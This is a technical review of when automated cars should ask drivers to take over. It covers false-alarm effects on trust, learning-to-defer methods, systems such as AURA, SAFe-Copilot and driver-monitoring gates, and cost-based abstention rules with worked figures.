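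In both simulator experiments, missed dangers had worse effects than false requests. This makes sense because a false request takes a few seconds of effort, whereas a miss leaves the driver facing an obstacle without warning. Chen and Liu found the largest delay when the system was right 93% of the time and drivers were also searching for a letter on a tablet. In that condition, drivers took 1.57 seconds longer to take over after a miss than after a correct request. Drivers may be least prepared for an error when the system is usually right.

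These results don't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Ayoub and colleagues told participants in advance that the car might give false alarms. Their simulator also switched off automated driving as soon as it issued a request, so drivers could hardly ignore it. A car that meets Regulation 157 keeps driving for ten seconds or more after a request. A driver who has learned that most requests are needless could use that time to keep reading, and trust ratings might not reveal this habit.

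In the test-track experiment, drivers spent about 35% of their time looking at the road and the controls before the request and about 44% in the ten minutes analyzed after it. The increase was similar whether or not the car displayed a "sensor malfunction" as the reason. Requests therefore made drivers more watchful but reduced the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to provide.

A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly towards oncoming traffic without warning. Despite the extra watching, nobody took over safely in time. Six people only just avoided leaving the lane completely, and 40 responded too late or not at all. DEKRA attributes much of this to the emails, books and other activities that participants had chosen for the drive.

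#### When false alarms become numerous

Increasing the number of false alarms can make warnings useless. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed people short videos of real driving and asked them to press a key when they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and beeps announced 80% of the hazards. The beeps helped people locate hazards up to about 0.4 seconds sooner.

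The second experiment had 48 drivers and included videos without hazards. Of 100 beeps, 20 were false for one group and 50 for the other. The beeps no longer helped either group, but they didn't make drivers slower than in a test without beeps, so the drivers had probably learned to ignore them. The drivers already averaged 93% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. Distracted drivers might have benefited more.

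Song and Wolfe point out that some earlier experiments found no loss of compliance when a session had eight or fewer false alarms. The simulator experiments in the table also had fewer than eight in each drive. Drivers may tolerate the first few needless requests and give up on the system later.

#### When requests train the driver

Repeated requests also give drivers practice, which probably explains why second takeovers were faster than first ones in the meta-analysis of takeover times. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which the first request strongly reduced trust, but trust rose from the first request to the eighth. Drivers may have taken the first request as a sign of failure and later ones as part of how the system works.

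Trust can recover after real failures too. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found in *How Can I Trust You?* that trust fell immediately after an automation failure in a Level 3 simulator, then recovered fully. In Chen and Liu's experiment, correct warnings after several errors only partly restored trust. The number of errors or the time allowed for recovery may explain the difference.

### A visible reason makes a difference

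A false alarm comes from a detection error, such as detecting a pedestrian who is not there. An unnecessary alarm responds to something real that turns out not to need action, such as a person at the curb who decides not to cross. Both are needless requests if the car could have handled the situation by itself, but drivers may judge them differently.

Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, tested 80 drivers in a simulator, some of whom received warnings that were right only 60% of the time. Compliance fell when a sound and a visual warning came for no apparent reason, but not when drivers could see a plausible reason. An earlier study of collision warnings, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues summarize, also found that drivers braked more often and slowed down more with unnecessary alarms than with false ones.

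A request beside a parked van is likely to seem reasonable even if nobody is behind it, because the driver can see the van and understand the concern. But a VLA may be uncertain because of a shadow or an unusual road marking that a person would barely notice. If the driver can't see a reason for a request, it will probably seem like a false alarm. None of these experiments used requests from a VLA.

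In its test-track study, DEKRA found no significant difference in trust between people who saw the sensor warning and people who received a request without a reason. Each person experienced only one such request, so the study does not show whether giving reasons helps when requests are repeated.

### Early warnings and explanations

The car can also ask the driver to watch the road before it asks them to drive. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this kind of warning in a simulator, in a situation much like the van example, where a parked truck or a bus stop hid the area beside a pedestrian crossing. Twelve seconds before the crossing, the car played a gong and said "Please monitor" while it continued to drive. In two of five cases, pedestrians started to cross when the car was five seconds away, and it asked the driver to take over. In the other three, nobody appeared.

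An earlier analysis of the experiment found that drivers took over faster and kept a greater margin before a collision when they received both messages than when they received only the takeover request. They also rated the two-stage system better on workload, trust and acceptance. Some of the benefit probably came from the extra time to prepare, which a car can give drivers only if it detects the possible danger early enough.

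Everyone looked up after the early message, on average within 0.7 seconds, but not everyone got their hands and feet ready. After two messages without a pedestrian, three of six drivers had moved their hands closer to the wheel or already had them there, and none of four had a foot ready. After two real takeovers, all three drivers with usable recordings had their hands ready and all four had a foot ready. The pattern fits a mild cry-wolf effect in which people still look up but prepare less, though these groups are too small to establish a rate.

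An early message burdens the driver less than a takeover does, so a car could send one when the evidence is ambiguous. Such a message is also more likely to be needless, because the danger has more time to disappear. At Level 3, frequent early messages would return to the driver much of the supervision that the system was meant to remove.

#### Does an explanation add load?

An explanation can help drivers find the danger, but they need time and attention to take it in. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes a simulator experiment on warnings sent from other vehicles. Drivers responded appropriately even when they could not see a reason for the warning. They seldom noticed the additional information in the warnings, and it caused confusion. The experiment did not use takeover requests, but it suggests that a driver in a hurry may not read a sentence on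 the dashboard.

More information can also make people feel better prepared than they are. Feng cites research in which drivers rated the information in a takeover request more highly without necessarily understanding the situation better. Feng adds that answering a question from the car takes attention, so asking "Can you see which lane is open?" is worthwhile only if the answer helps enough to justify the delay.

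Wording affects what drivers think they have to do. "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and Feng warns that a language model's paraphrase may change how much certainty or permission a message implies. Using fixed phrases in the request itself would prevent such changes. A longer explanation could wait until the car has stopped, and might still help the driver understand a needless request. The explanation would have to be true, though, and the reason a driving model gives often reveals little about why it chose its plan.

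### What measures of workload miss

Researchers measure workload through drivers' own ratings, their eye movements and signals from the body. Each method has a different blind spot.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How demanding the driver found the situation | Changes between questions, and the effort of answering them |
| Gaze | Where the driver looks and for how long | Whether the driver understands what is there |
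| Heart rate and its variability | Stress or drowsiness | The cause of the change, and dangers the driver has not noticed |
| EEG | Changes in alertness | Whether the driver knows what to do |

The silent drift on the test track barely affected heart-rate variability because, DEKRA explains, most people noticed the danger very late or not at all. A car that took a steady heartbeat as a sign that the driver was coping would have been wrong at the most dangerous moment of the drive.

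Bodily signals also reflect several states at once. Ayoub and colleagues cite a study in which both trust and mental workload affected skin conductance, which changes with sweating. A change in skin conductance alone therefore cannot show whether a driver is overloaded or has stopped trusting the car.

Combining signals helps less than the headline results suggest. Ayoub and colleagues trained a program to recognize trust from gaze, heart rate and skin conductance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of trusting moments it found with how often it was right when it predicted trust, was 89.1%. But people were trusting in 1,745 of the 2,229 recorded moments, so always answering "trust" would have scored 87.8%. With equal numbers of trusting and distrustful moments, the program was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals therefore contain information about trust,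 but a car that acted on them would often misjudge its driver.

### How many requests are too many?

The experiments described here varied how many alarms were false, how reliable the system was, or whether drivers could see a reason for a request. None tried to find how many requests per hour drivers would tolerate. Requests also came far more often in the simulators than anyone would want on the road. Drivers in Ayoub and colleagues' experiment received four false requests in about half an hour. In Chen and Liu's least reliable condition, there were up to six in about 15 minutes of automated driving, or up to about 24 an hour.

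These drivers still responded, but that does not make such rates acceptable. They knew they were in an experiment, and each session was short. A car owner can switch the system off or, over several months, stop taking its requests seriously.

A single limit would also combine two problems. Ten justified requests in an hour could exhaust a driver without damaging trust in the alarm. A driver who gets one needless request a week might have hardly any extra work but slowly learn to ignore the alarm. To set a limit, researchers would need to vary the number of requests and the share of needless ones separately, and follow the same drivers long enough to see whether their habits change.

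## How do existing systems decide whether the model or the human should drive?

A model's uncertainty about its plan is a good reason to hand over only if the driver is likely to do better. Many alarms don't check this. Conformal alarms, for instance, set a threshold on the model's own score and don't estimate how well the driver would cope. Learning-to-defer methods train systems to compare the model with the human directly, but most of that research is in fields such as medical imaging.

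### Learning to defer

A learning-to-defer system has a classifier h, which answers a question, and a rejector r, which either uses that answer (r = 0) or passes the case to a human (r = 1). Training tries to minimize a loss, which Mou and colleagues give as

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}].

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer and m is the human's answer. 1{…} is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. Only the system's error counts when it answers by itself, and only the human's when it defers, so handing over a case does not help if the human gets it wrong.

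The rule with the lowest possible loss is to defer whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ the probability of the most likely answer,

in other words, whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the best possible classifier. The invented figures below show how this differs from deferring when the model is least sure.

| Scene | Model is right | Human is right | Effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
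| A parked van hides part of the pavement | 55% | 50% | −5 points |
| A police officer waves traffic through a red light | 75% | 95% | +20 points |
| The road is clear | 99% | 98% | −1 point |

An alarm based on the model's confidence would first hand over control beside the van. Learning to defer would hand over control only at the red light, where the driver understands something the model does not. The two approaches agree if the driver is equally reliable in every scene, because then only the model's confidence varies.

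The system treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer, and also that of "defer" whenever the human was right. Each training example therefore needs both the correct answer and the human's answer. To apply this to handovers, researchers would need to know how drivers perform after taking over in many kinds of scenes, including those the car could have handled alone.

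*CAREFUL JUDGE* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by assuming that the human is always right. Its system, CARE, refers a case to a human when its confidence falls below a calibrated threshold, and learns from the answers so that it can refer similar cases less often. On four datasets, including one from driving, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with. Assuming that the human is right may be reasonable when someone is reviewing recorded cases without time pressure, but the frequent crashes in the motorway road-works experiment suggest that it is not reasonable for a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

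### When the human's skill changes

Standard learning to defer also treats the human's reliability as constant over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They therefore replace P(m = y | x) with P_t(m_t = y | x), the human's chance of being right on input x at time t.

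One version of the system learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and can take into account whether the human's last known answer was correct. Both versions assign more cases to the model when the human's accuracy drops.

The first test used sequences of 50 everyday images and simulated humans whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. One annotator's accuracy fell sharply after about 30 images. For that annotator, the recurrent version raised the combined accuracy of human and model from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest one.

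In a test with chest X-rays, average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The human was again simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see. The size of this gain is therefore weak evidence about real radiologists and even weaker evidence about drivers.

Most of the improvement on the image task came from learning when the human's accuracy usually drops. The recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points when it got no feedback on the human's answers. Feedback mattered more when the human departed from the usual pattern. Drivers may do so often, because their tiredness depends on how they slept the night before as well as on the length of the trip.

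A car would also get little feedback on how well the driver copes, because that feedback comes only from handovers, which a good Level 3 system should rarely need. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that seldom defers cannot detect when the human recovers. They suggest that the rejector could instead use measurements of the person's current state, which a driver-monitoring system might provide.

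Another drawback of their rule is that the model keeps more decisions when the driver is tired, even if the model is unsure. A car can slow down or stop when neither the model nor the driver is reliable, but the loss above does not include that option.

It also ignores how long a handover takes. In a car, the comparison should be between

P(driver succeeds | scene, driver's state, time left) and P(model succeeds | scene).

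Suppose the model has an 80% chance of handling a scene. A driver absorbed in an email might have a 95% chance with ten seconds' warning but only 60% with three. The same model uncertainty would justify a takeover request with ten seconds left but not with three. A handover decision should therefore depend on the model's uncertainty, the driver's readiness and the time left.

### AURA: an instruction may be enough

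*AURA* (Ma, He et al., 2026) introduces a VLA for sidewalk delivery robots supervised by a remote operator. The operator can take full control with a joystick or give the robot an instruction, which can be a typed phrase such as "slow down", a path drawn on the camera image, or an arrow showing direction and speed. When given an instruction, the robot works out the detailed movements itself.

Before the robot carries out a planned action, a judgment module has three options. It can execute the action, add a human instruction to guide the model, or trigger a full takeover. To check for collisions, it projects the planned path, at the robot's full width, onto the front camera image. A separate model marks the pixels that show obstacles, walls and other impassable areas. The module calls for a takeover if

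(path pixels that are impassable) / (all path pixels) > 0.10.

If the path covers 20,000 pixels, for example, an overlap of more than 2,000 triggers a takeover. But nearby ground fills much more of a camera image than distant ground, so an obstacle at the far end of the path may cover less than 10% of the path's pixels until the robot gets close. In a car, this could delay the takeover request. The rule would also miss the danger beside the parked van, because the visible path past the van is clear.

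The other criterion uses a large VLM to compare the planned path with the one a human operator followed in a recording. The VLM calls for a takeover if the plan clearly departs from the operator's route or looks unsafe. This works on recorded drives but not during live operation, when the operator's future path is unknown. Neither criterion uses the model's uncertainty, although AURA's planner calculates a confidence score for each candidate path.

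Ma and colleagues tested the module on 29 recorded scenarios, with deliberately inaccurate navigation targets. They assumed that each full takeover lasted two seconds.

| System and type of guidance | Time under human control | Interventions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| CityWalker, navigation targets | 54.5% | 17 |
| MBRA, navigation targets | 41.6% | 13 |
| AURA, navigation targets | 22.4% | 7 |
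| AURA, typed instructions | 12.5% | 10 |
| AURA, drawn paths | 7.7% | 9 |

According to the paper's abstract, AURA reduces the frequency of takeovers by more than 44%. That figure matches the drop in the share of time under human control, from 22.4% to 12.5%, but the number of separate interventions rose from about seven to ten per minute. With instructions, the operator did less work in total but was interrupted more often, and the interruptions may matter more for a driver who is reading.

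A further test of AURA covered 16 real sidewalk routes with a total length of 2.8 km. People controlled the robot for 1.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for NoMaD, the next best system, but they still made 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres. The test used live operators, but they were supervising a robot remotely, not returning to the wheel after doing something else.

### SAFe-Copilot: deciding after the driver acts

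*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order of a handover in one of its two modes. The driver intervenes first, for instance by steering or braking, and a VLM then decides which plan the car should follow.

The VLM, OpenAI's o3, receives three front-camera images taken half a second apart. It also receives a written description of the driver's actions and attention, the car's speed and the automated plan. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then chooses the driver's plan or the automated plan, or proposes an alternative. In one scenario, the driver steers left around an open car door while traffic approaches in the other lane, and the VLM combines elements of both plans.

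SAFe-Copilot lets a VLM reject the driver's plan based on its judgment about the scene. This is a much broader basis for overruling the driver than the one in UN Regulation No. 157, which allows a lane keeping system to suppress driver input that would create an imminent collision risk.

The researchers tested these decisions with a simulated human who proposed a correct plan in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. A correct plan avoided a collision and let the car complete its route.

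| How often the human was right | Accuracy if the car always follows the human | SAFe-Copilot's accuracy | Correct human plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 93.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 90.0% | 100% |

The results suggest that the VLM can tell many good interventions from bad ones, but the test was small. The percentages in the middle row fit a test with 30 cases, in which the system accepted all 15 correct plans and two of the 15 incorrect ones. Even with no errors on 15 correct plans, the true rate of rejecting correct plans could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The last row is also inconsistent, because its figures and the reported precision of 80% would require the human to be right in 40% of cases, not 25%.

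In an online survey, 38 people judged the system's decisions in 40 scenarios, and the researchers report 92% agreement. That figure includes the 6.6% of answers in which people found the decision acceptable but had a better plan. The respondents had an average of 3.3 years' driving experience. They saw still images with written descriptions, so the survey measures their opinion of a decision, not their ability to take over.

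SAFe-Copilot's other mode is closer to a takeover request. The system asks for human input when an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The score is

u = (α × variation within a frame + β × variation between frames) / (α + β).

Variation within a frame measures how much the planner's candidate paths differ at one moment. Variation between frames measures how much the average path changes from one moment to the next. The weights on these two measures, α and β, were chosen by experiment. If both weights are 1 and the measures are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.5. The score shares the weaknesses of other scores based on disagreement. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) also uses a threshold to trigger takeovers, then uses the human's actions to train the driving model.

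Nguyen and colleagues tested the request mode on 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The collision rate fell from 46.1% to 38.9%, a difference of 13 scenarios, and route completion rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. They report 90% recall for the uncertainty module but give no rate of needless requests. They also leave more extensive human-in-the-loop testing to future work, so the results do not show what would happen if a distracted driver had to provide the input.

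The decision to request input depends only on the planner's uncertainty. The VLM takes the driver's attention into account when it chooses between the plans, after the driver has already acted.

### Can the car trust its reading of the driver?

A car that takes the driver's readiness into account has to measure it, and that measurement may be wrong. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies abstention to this problem. A small model uses video of the driver, heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as low or high. A gate then decides whether to accept the classification, abstain and trigger a safety intervention, or consult a slower VLM, but it does not decide who should drive.

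The gate estimates the probability that the classification is correct. Its inputs include the model's confidence, the quality of the heart and skin signals, and whether a video-only version of the model gives a different classification. It can also use the predicted downsides of each possible response. If the estimated probability reaches a threshold, the gate accepts the classification.

To set that threshold, the researchers scored the outcomes on a separate set of recordings. They rewarded correct accepted classifications and penalized errors, abstentions and delays, with a larger penalty for mistaking high demand for low demand than for the reverse. This is similar to setting a takeover threshold by expected loss, except that the decision here is whether to accept the monitor's output.

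| High-demand recordings | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as low demand | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| Left without a classification | 0% | 12.7% |
| Total not correctly recognized | 17.4% | 18.0% |

The gate mostly turned wrong classifications into abstentions. This is useful if the car responds sensibly to them, because "unknown" is safer than wrongly reporting low demand. The additional inputs also helped. With the model's confidence alone and the same answer rate of 84%, the system classified 10.3% of high-demand recordings as low.

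Another version of the gate, reported by Qiu and colleagues, reduced the number of high-demand recordings classified as low from 658 to 273, out of 3,788. But it also classified 131 of 466 low-demand recordings as high, compared with three without the gate. A car that treated high demand as a reason not to hand over would then often keep control from a driver who was able to respond.

In that comparison, adding predicted costs reduced the share of high-demand cases classified as low demand from 7.2% to 5.1%, but slightly increased the total number not recognized as high demand. In a stricter test on the hardest combinations of driver and scenario, the gate without these predictions made fewer such errors. A threshold that works for the average driver may therefore fail for a particular one.

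Demand also differs from readiness, since someone concentrating on heavy traffic may be under high demand and fully prepared to steer. The labels follow the scenario each person experienced, and a program given only the scenario achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 90.9%, almost the same as the model's 91.0%. Other tests suggest that the model learned something beyond the scenario, but the 91.0% figure does not show how well it would recognize an unprepared driver.

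The slower VLM would be of little help. It took 8.6 seconds per recording, most of a ten-second time budget, while the small model took three milliseconds. The VLM's balanced accuracy was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. All these results come from recordings, so no driver received a warning or a takeover request based on the gate's decision.

### Predicting what the driver will do next

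A handover depends on the driver's state now and on how ready they will be in a few seconds. *Driver-WM* (Chi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model of the driver that predicts how their posture will change in response to traffic. The model takes about 1.5 seconds of images from inside and outside the car and predicts the positions of 136 points on the driver's body over the next 1.5 seconds. It also classifies the driver's behavior and emotion.

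Assuming that the driver would not move gave a lower average error than Driver-WM, 52.9 pixels against 71.5, in images 1,920 pixels wide. Drivers sit still most of the time, so this average may hide how well the model predicts the movements that matter. In the 10% of clips with the most movement, the average errors were almost equal, at 139.2 pixels for no movement and 138.0 for Driver-WM. At the last predicted moment in those clips, Driver-WM's error was lower, at 155.8 pixels against 178.6.

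The evidence that traffic helps predict the driver's movements is weak. When Chi and colleagues removed the outside images from the trained model, its predictions changed considerably, so it does rely on them. But a version trained without those images predicted posture with almost the same average error, 71.7 pixels, and a slightly lower error in the clips with the most movement. The outside images did improve the model's recognition of emotions.

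Driver-WM makes no takeover decision, and its tests used recorded clips. It predicts 1.5 seconds ahead, which is less than the average takeover time in driver experiments. A car could use it to predict whether a hand is about to reach the wheel, but not whether a person reading an email will understand what is happening on the road ten seconds later.

### Which inputs does each decision use?

Some systems take the driver's performance into account only after the handover has begun. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) adjusts how much control the driver has according to time and how well the driver follows the intended path. This helps determine how quickly the car gives up control, but something else has to start the takeover. In human-in-the-loop lane-change tests, the framework reduced deviations from the path and steering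 effort compared with conventional transitions.

| System | Model's doubt about driving | Driver's readiness | Time left before the danger | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | No, checks the path for obstacles | No | No | Remote operators of a sidewalk robot |
| SAFe-Copilot, after the driver intervenes | Yes | Yes, as a written description | No | Simulated human and survey respondents |
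| SAFe-Copilot, requesting input | Yes | No | No | No live driver reported |
| Selective driver monitoring | No, only doubt about its reading of the driver | Partly, through demand | No | Recorded drivers |
| Driver-WM | No | Partly, through predicted posture | No | Recorded drivers |
| Adaptive transition | No | Yes, through steering performance | No, uses time to adjust the transfer | People in the loop |

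None of these systems uses all three inputs to decide whether to hand over. The Level 3 lane-change proposal fills one gap by comparing the time budget with the driver's expected takeover time, but the comparison is only as accurate as the estimate of that takeover time.

Connecting the existing parts would not be enough, because their outputs measure different things. SAFe-Copilot's score measures variation between paths, and Qiu and colleagues' gate estimates whether a demand classification is correct. Neither gives the probability that the model or the driver would handle the next ten seconds safely.

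The road-works experiment recorded takeovers with different warning times and known outcomes, which is the kind of data needed for the driver's side of the comparison. For the model's side, researchers could run a driving model through the same scenes without a takeover and record its uncertainty and whether it crashed. They could then train a system to predict when a handover would improve the outcome.

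Such a system would still need a fallback for when it can't assess the driver. Qiu and colleagues' gate left about 16% of recordings unclassified. If the driving model's confidence is also low, the car has no good basis for choosing between the model and the driver, but it can still slow down.

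## How do missed dangers trade off against needless requests?

Engineers who set the threshold of a takeover alarm must decide how many needless requests to accept to avoid one missed danger. That number depends on how much harm each error does and on how well the driver would cope.

### The risk-coverage curve

For models that answer questions, researchers usually show the trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the two quantities. The horizontal axis is the answer rate, the share of cases in which the model answers instead of abstaining. The vertical axis is the selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers:

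risk = (wrong answers) / (cases answered).

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) draws the curve by sorting the test cases by the model's confidence, highest first, and calculating the risk for the first case, the first two, and so on. Suppose a model accepts five plans as safe, and the third and fifth in this order are unsafe. The risk is zero after one or two plans, 33% after three, 25% after four and 40% after all five. The average of these five values, about 20%, is the area under the curve. The area is smaller when the errors are among the cases with the lowest confidence.

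*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured the trade-off between answer rate and error rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about videos. When the model answered 98.7% of the questions, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. A higher confidence threshold lowered the answer rate to 63.7% and the error rate to 9.4%. The roughly 105 additional abstentions removed about 52 wrong answers and 53 correct ones, so about half of these abstentions were needless.

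Ortiz then gave the model six frames from each video instead of up to 18. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track how much evidence the model has. However, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, with the model answering 53.7% of the time. Its confidence apparently fell enough in the hardest cases to keep the threshold useful.

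The area under the curve is a poor guide to choosing a takeover alarm because it gives every answer rate the same weight. A car that judged its plan once a second and requested a takeover after 1% of those judgments would do so 36 times an hour, so only answer rates very close to 100% matter in practice. The curve also doesn't measure what happens after the model abstains.

### Chow's rule

In 1970, Chow published a rule for deciding when to abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore abstain when

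p ≤ 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible labels and c = 0.2. The model answers if either label has a probability above 80% and otherwise abstains. It does not need the exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

In a car, the threshold is much lower. If a crash is 200 times as bad as an interruption, c is 0.5%, and the car should request a takeover whenever its plan has more than a 0.5% chance of failing. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and error costs, which are usually unknown. This objection is serious here because even the best-calibrated model in Mammen and colleagues' driving-theory test was off by far more than half a percentage point.

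*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an abstention cost c(x) that depends on the case x. This version is necessary for driving because a handover is much riskier when the driver has three seconds to take over than when they have ten.

### Comparing the options by expected loss

In its simplest form, Chow's rule assigns abstention a fixed price. But a driver who takes over can also crash, the chance of a crash rises as time runs out, and each request can change how the driver responds to the next. An expected-loss comparison can include all of this by adding up what each option costs on average:

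- acting costs m × C
- handing over costs h × C + I
- stopping costs S

Here m is the chance that the model fails, and h is the chance that the driver fails after a request. C is the loss from a crash, I is the loss from the interruption, and S is the total loss from stopping, including the delay and the risk that another car hits this one from behind.

The table applies this to the parked van, using only invented figures. The penalty is 1,000 for a crash, 12 for stopping and normally 5 for an interruption. The model has a 2% chance of failing.

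| Situation | Acting | Handing over | Stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds left, driver fails in 0.5% of cases | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 12 | Hand over |
| 3 seconds left, driver fails in 3% of cases | 20 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 12 | Stop |
| 10 seconds left, many earlier requests, interruption costs 15 | 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 12 | Stop |

Handing over is better than acting if m > h + I/C, and better than stopping if h < (S − I)/C. With an interruption cost (I) of 5, handing over is better than stopping only if the driver's chance of failing (h) is below 0.7%. With an interruption cost of 15, the limit is negative, so stopping is better than handing over even to a driver who never fails.

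The higher interruption cost represents the harm that needless requests do to later ones, and each request's share of that harm should be counted against it. The third row keeps the driver's chance of failing at 0.5%, but frequent requests could raise that too.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the driver's failure rate. If the driver failed in 0.8% of cases instead of 0.5%, the loss from the first handover would rise to 13, and stopping would be better. Researchers would need about 600 takeovers in comparable conditions without a single crash to show with 95% confidence that drivers fail at most 0.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues recorded enough takeovers, but all in one deliberately difficult scenario.

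Slowing down could be better than all three options. If the delay counted as a loss of 2, slowing would be better than the handover in the first row as long as it reduced the model's chance of failing from 2% to below 0.8%. This is plausible beside the van, because a slower car needs much less distance to stop.

#### When waiting is better

The car can also wait for a better view. If it waits until the driver's time budget has shrunk from ten seconds to three, it can still stop before the van, so it loses only the chance of an early handover.

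Suppose a closer view has probability q of showing that the van is harmless. If it does, the car drives past with no penalty. Otherwise, the car stops, with a penalty of 12. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore (1 − q) × 12, which is less than the 10 for an early handover if q is above one in six. An early request makes sense only if a few more seconds of driving are unlikely to show that the van is harmless.

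How long the car can wait before asking the driver to take over depends on the driver. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (2014) limited the probability of an accident, for example to 1%, and then minimized false alarms. It counts a warning as false if the driver reacts faster than the warning allowed for. In one example, using an individual driver's reaction times instead of those of the whole population reduced the false-alarm rate to 29.5%. Similarly, a car tuned to a driver who usually takes over quickly could gather more evidence before asking. Personal timing did not remove the trade-off, however, because later warnings still made accidents more likely.

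### Rare dangers make most alarms false

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common dangers are as well as on the quality of the monitor. If d is the share of unsafe frames, T the share of unsafe frames flagged and F the share of safe frames flagged, then

genuine share = dT / (dT + (1 − d)F).

Marques and colleagues built a conformal monitor called SLLCP. With Qwen, it flagged 89.6% of unsafe frames and 51.8% of safe ones in a test where 16% of frames were unsafe. The table compares that test with a hypothetical road where one frame in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor flags the same percentages of unsafe and safe frames.

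| | SLLCP's test | Imagined road |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames flagged | 2,230 of 2,489 | 896 of 1,000 |
| Safe frames flagged | 6,650 of 12,832 | 5,179,000 of 9,999,000 |
| Genuine alarms | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 5,800 |

People who overlook this effect commit the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) discusses the fallacy for software that detects network intrusions, following a warning Stefan Axelsson published in 2000. For half the alarms on the imagined road to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one safe frame in 11,000. Most machine-learning detectors in cybersecurity flag about one harmless case in 100, and a rare few flag one in 1,000.

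With the invented penalties from the van example, preventing a crash saves at most 1,000, which equals the penalty for 200 interruptions. If every alarm on the imagined road became a takeover request, the driver would receive about 5,800 requests for each genuine one. The penalty for those interruptions would total 29,000, far more than the 1,000 saved, even if drivers never crashed after taking over.

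Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more dangers. *TRIM* (2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor that looks for failures in a 3D object detector. To catch 50% of the failures, its best version had a false-alarm rate of 23.9%. The rate rose to 64.2% for catching 90% of the failures, 75.9% for 95% and at least 91.9% for 99%. Each additional percentage point of failures caught added about one point to the false-alarm rate between 50% and 90%, but about four points between 95% and 99%.

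For most of the VLMs that Oh and Lee tested, counterfactual training only made the model more cautious. Training of this kind moves a model along a curve like this one, reducing missed dangers but increasing needless requests. A better monitor catches more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

### From flagged frames to takeover requests

A monitor may flag dozens of consecutive frames as the car approaches one van, but the driver needs only one request. The figures for SLLCP count frames, so they do not show how many requests a driver would receive per hour.

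*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that checks the plans of four driving planners on recorded drives from nuScenes. Consecutive flagged frames count as one alarm, and an alarm is false if none of the plans during it or in the next three seconds would have led to a collision. With one false alarm allowed every two minutes, the best version of the monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one allowed every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%.

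Those limits correspond to 30 and 120 false alarms an hour, far too many for takeover requests. The planners were also far from fit for the road, as their plans entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds. Xiong and colleagues point out that their 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

#### What filtering gains and costs

Engineers can reduce brief false alarms by requiring stronger or longer-lasting evidence. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds in a monitor for situations such as a stopped school bus or an approaching emergency vehicle. The alarm starts when the risk rises above the upper threshold and stops only when it falls below the lower one, so small fluctuations do not switch it on and off. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, this filter reduced the share of frames with false alarms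 from 8.29% to 0.98%.

At ten frames a second, that leaves about 176 flagged frames, which could form anything from one 18-second alarm to 176 separate ones. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many alarms there were or how much the filter delays a genuine one. They mention handover as a possible use for the monitor but leave it to future work.

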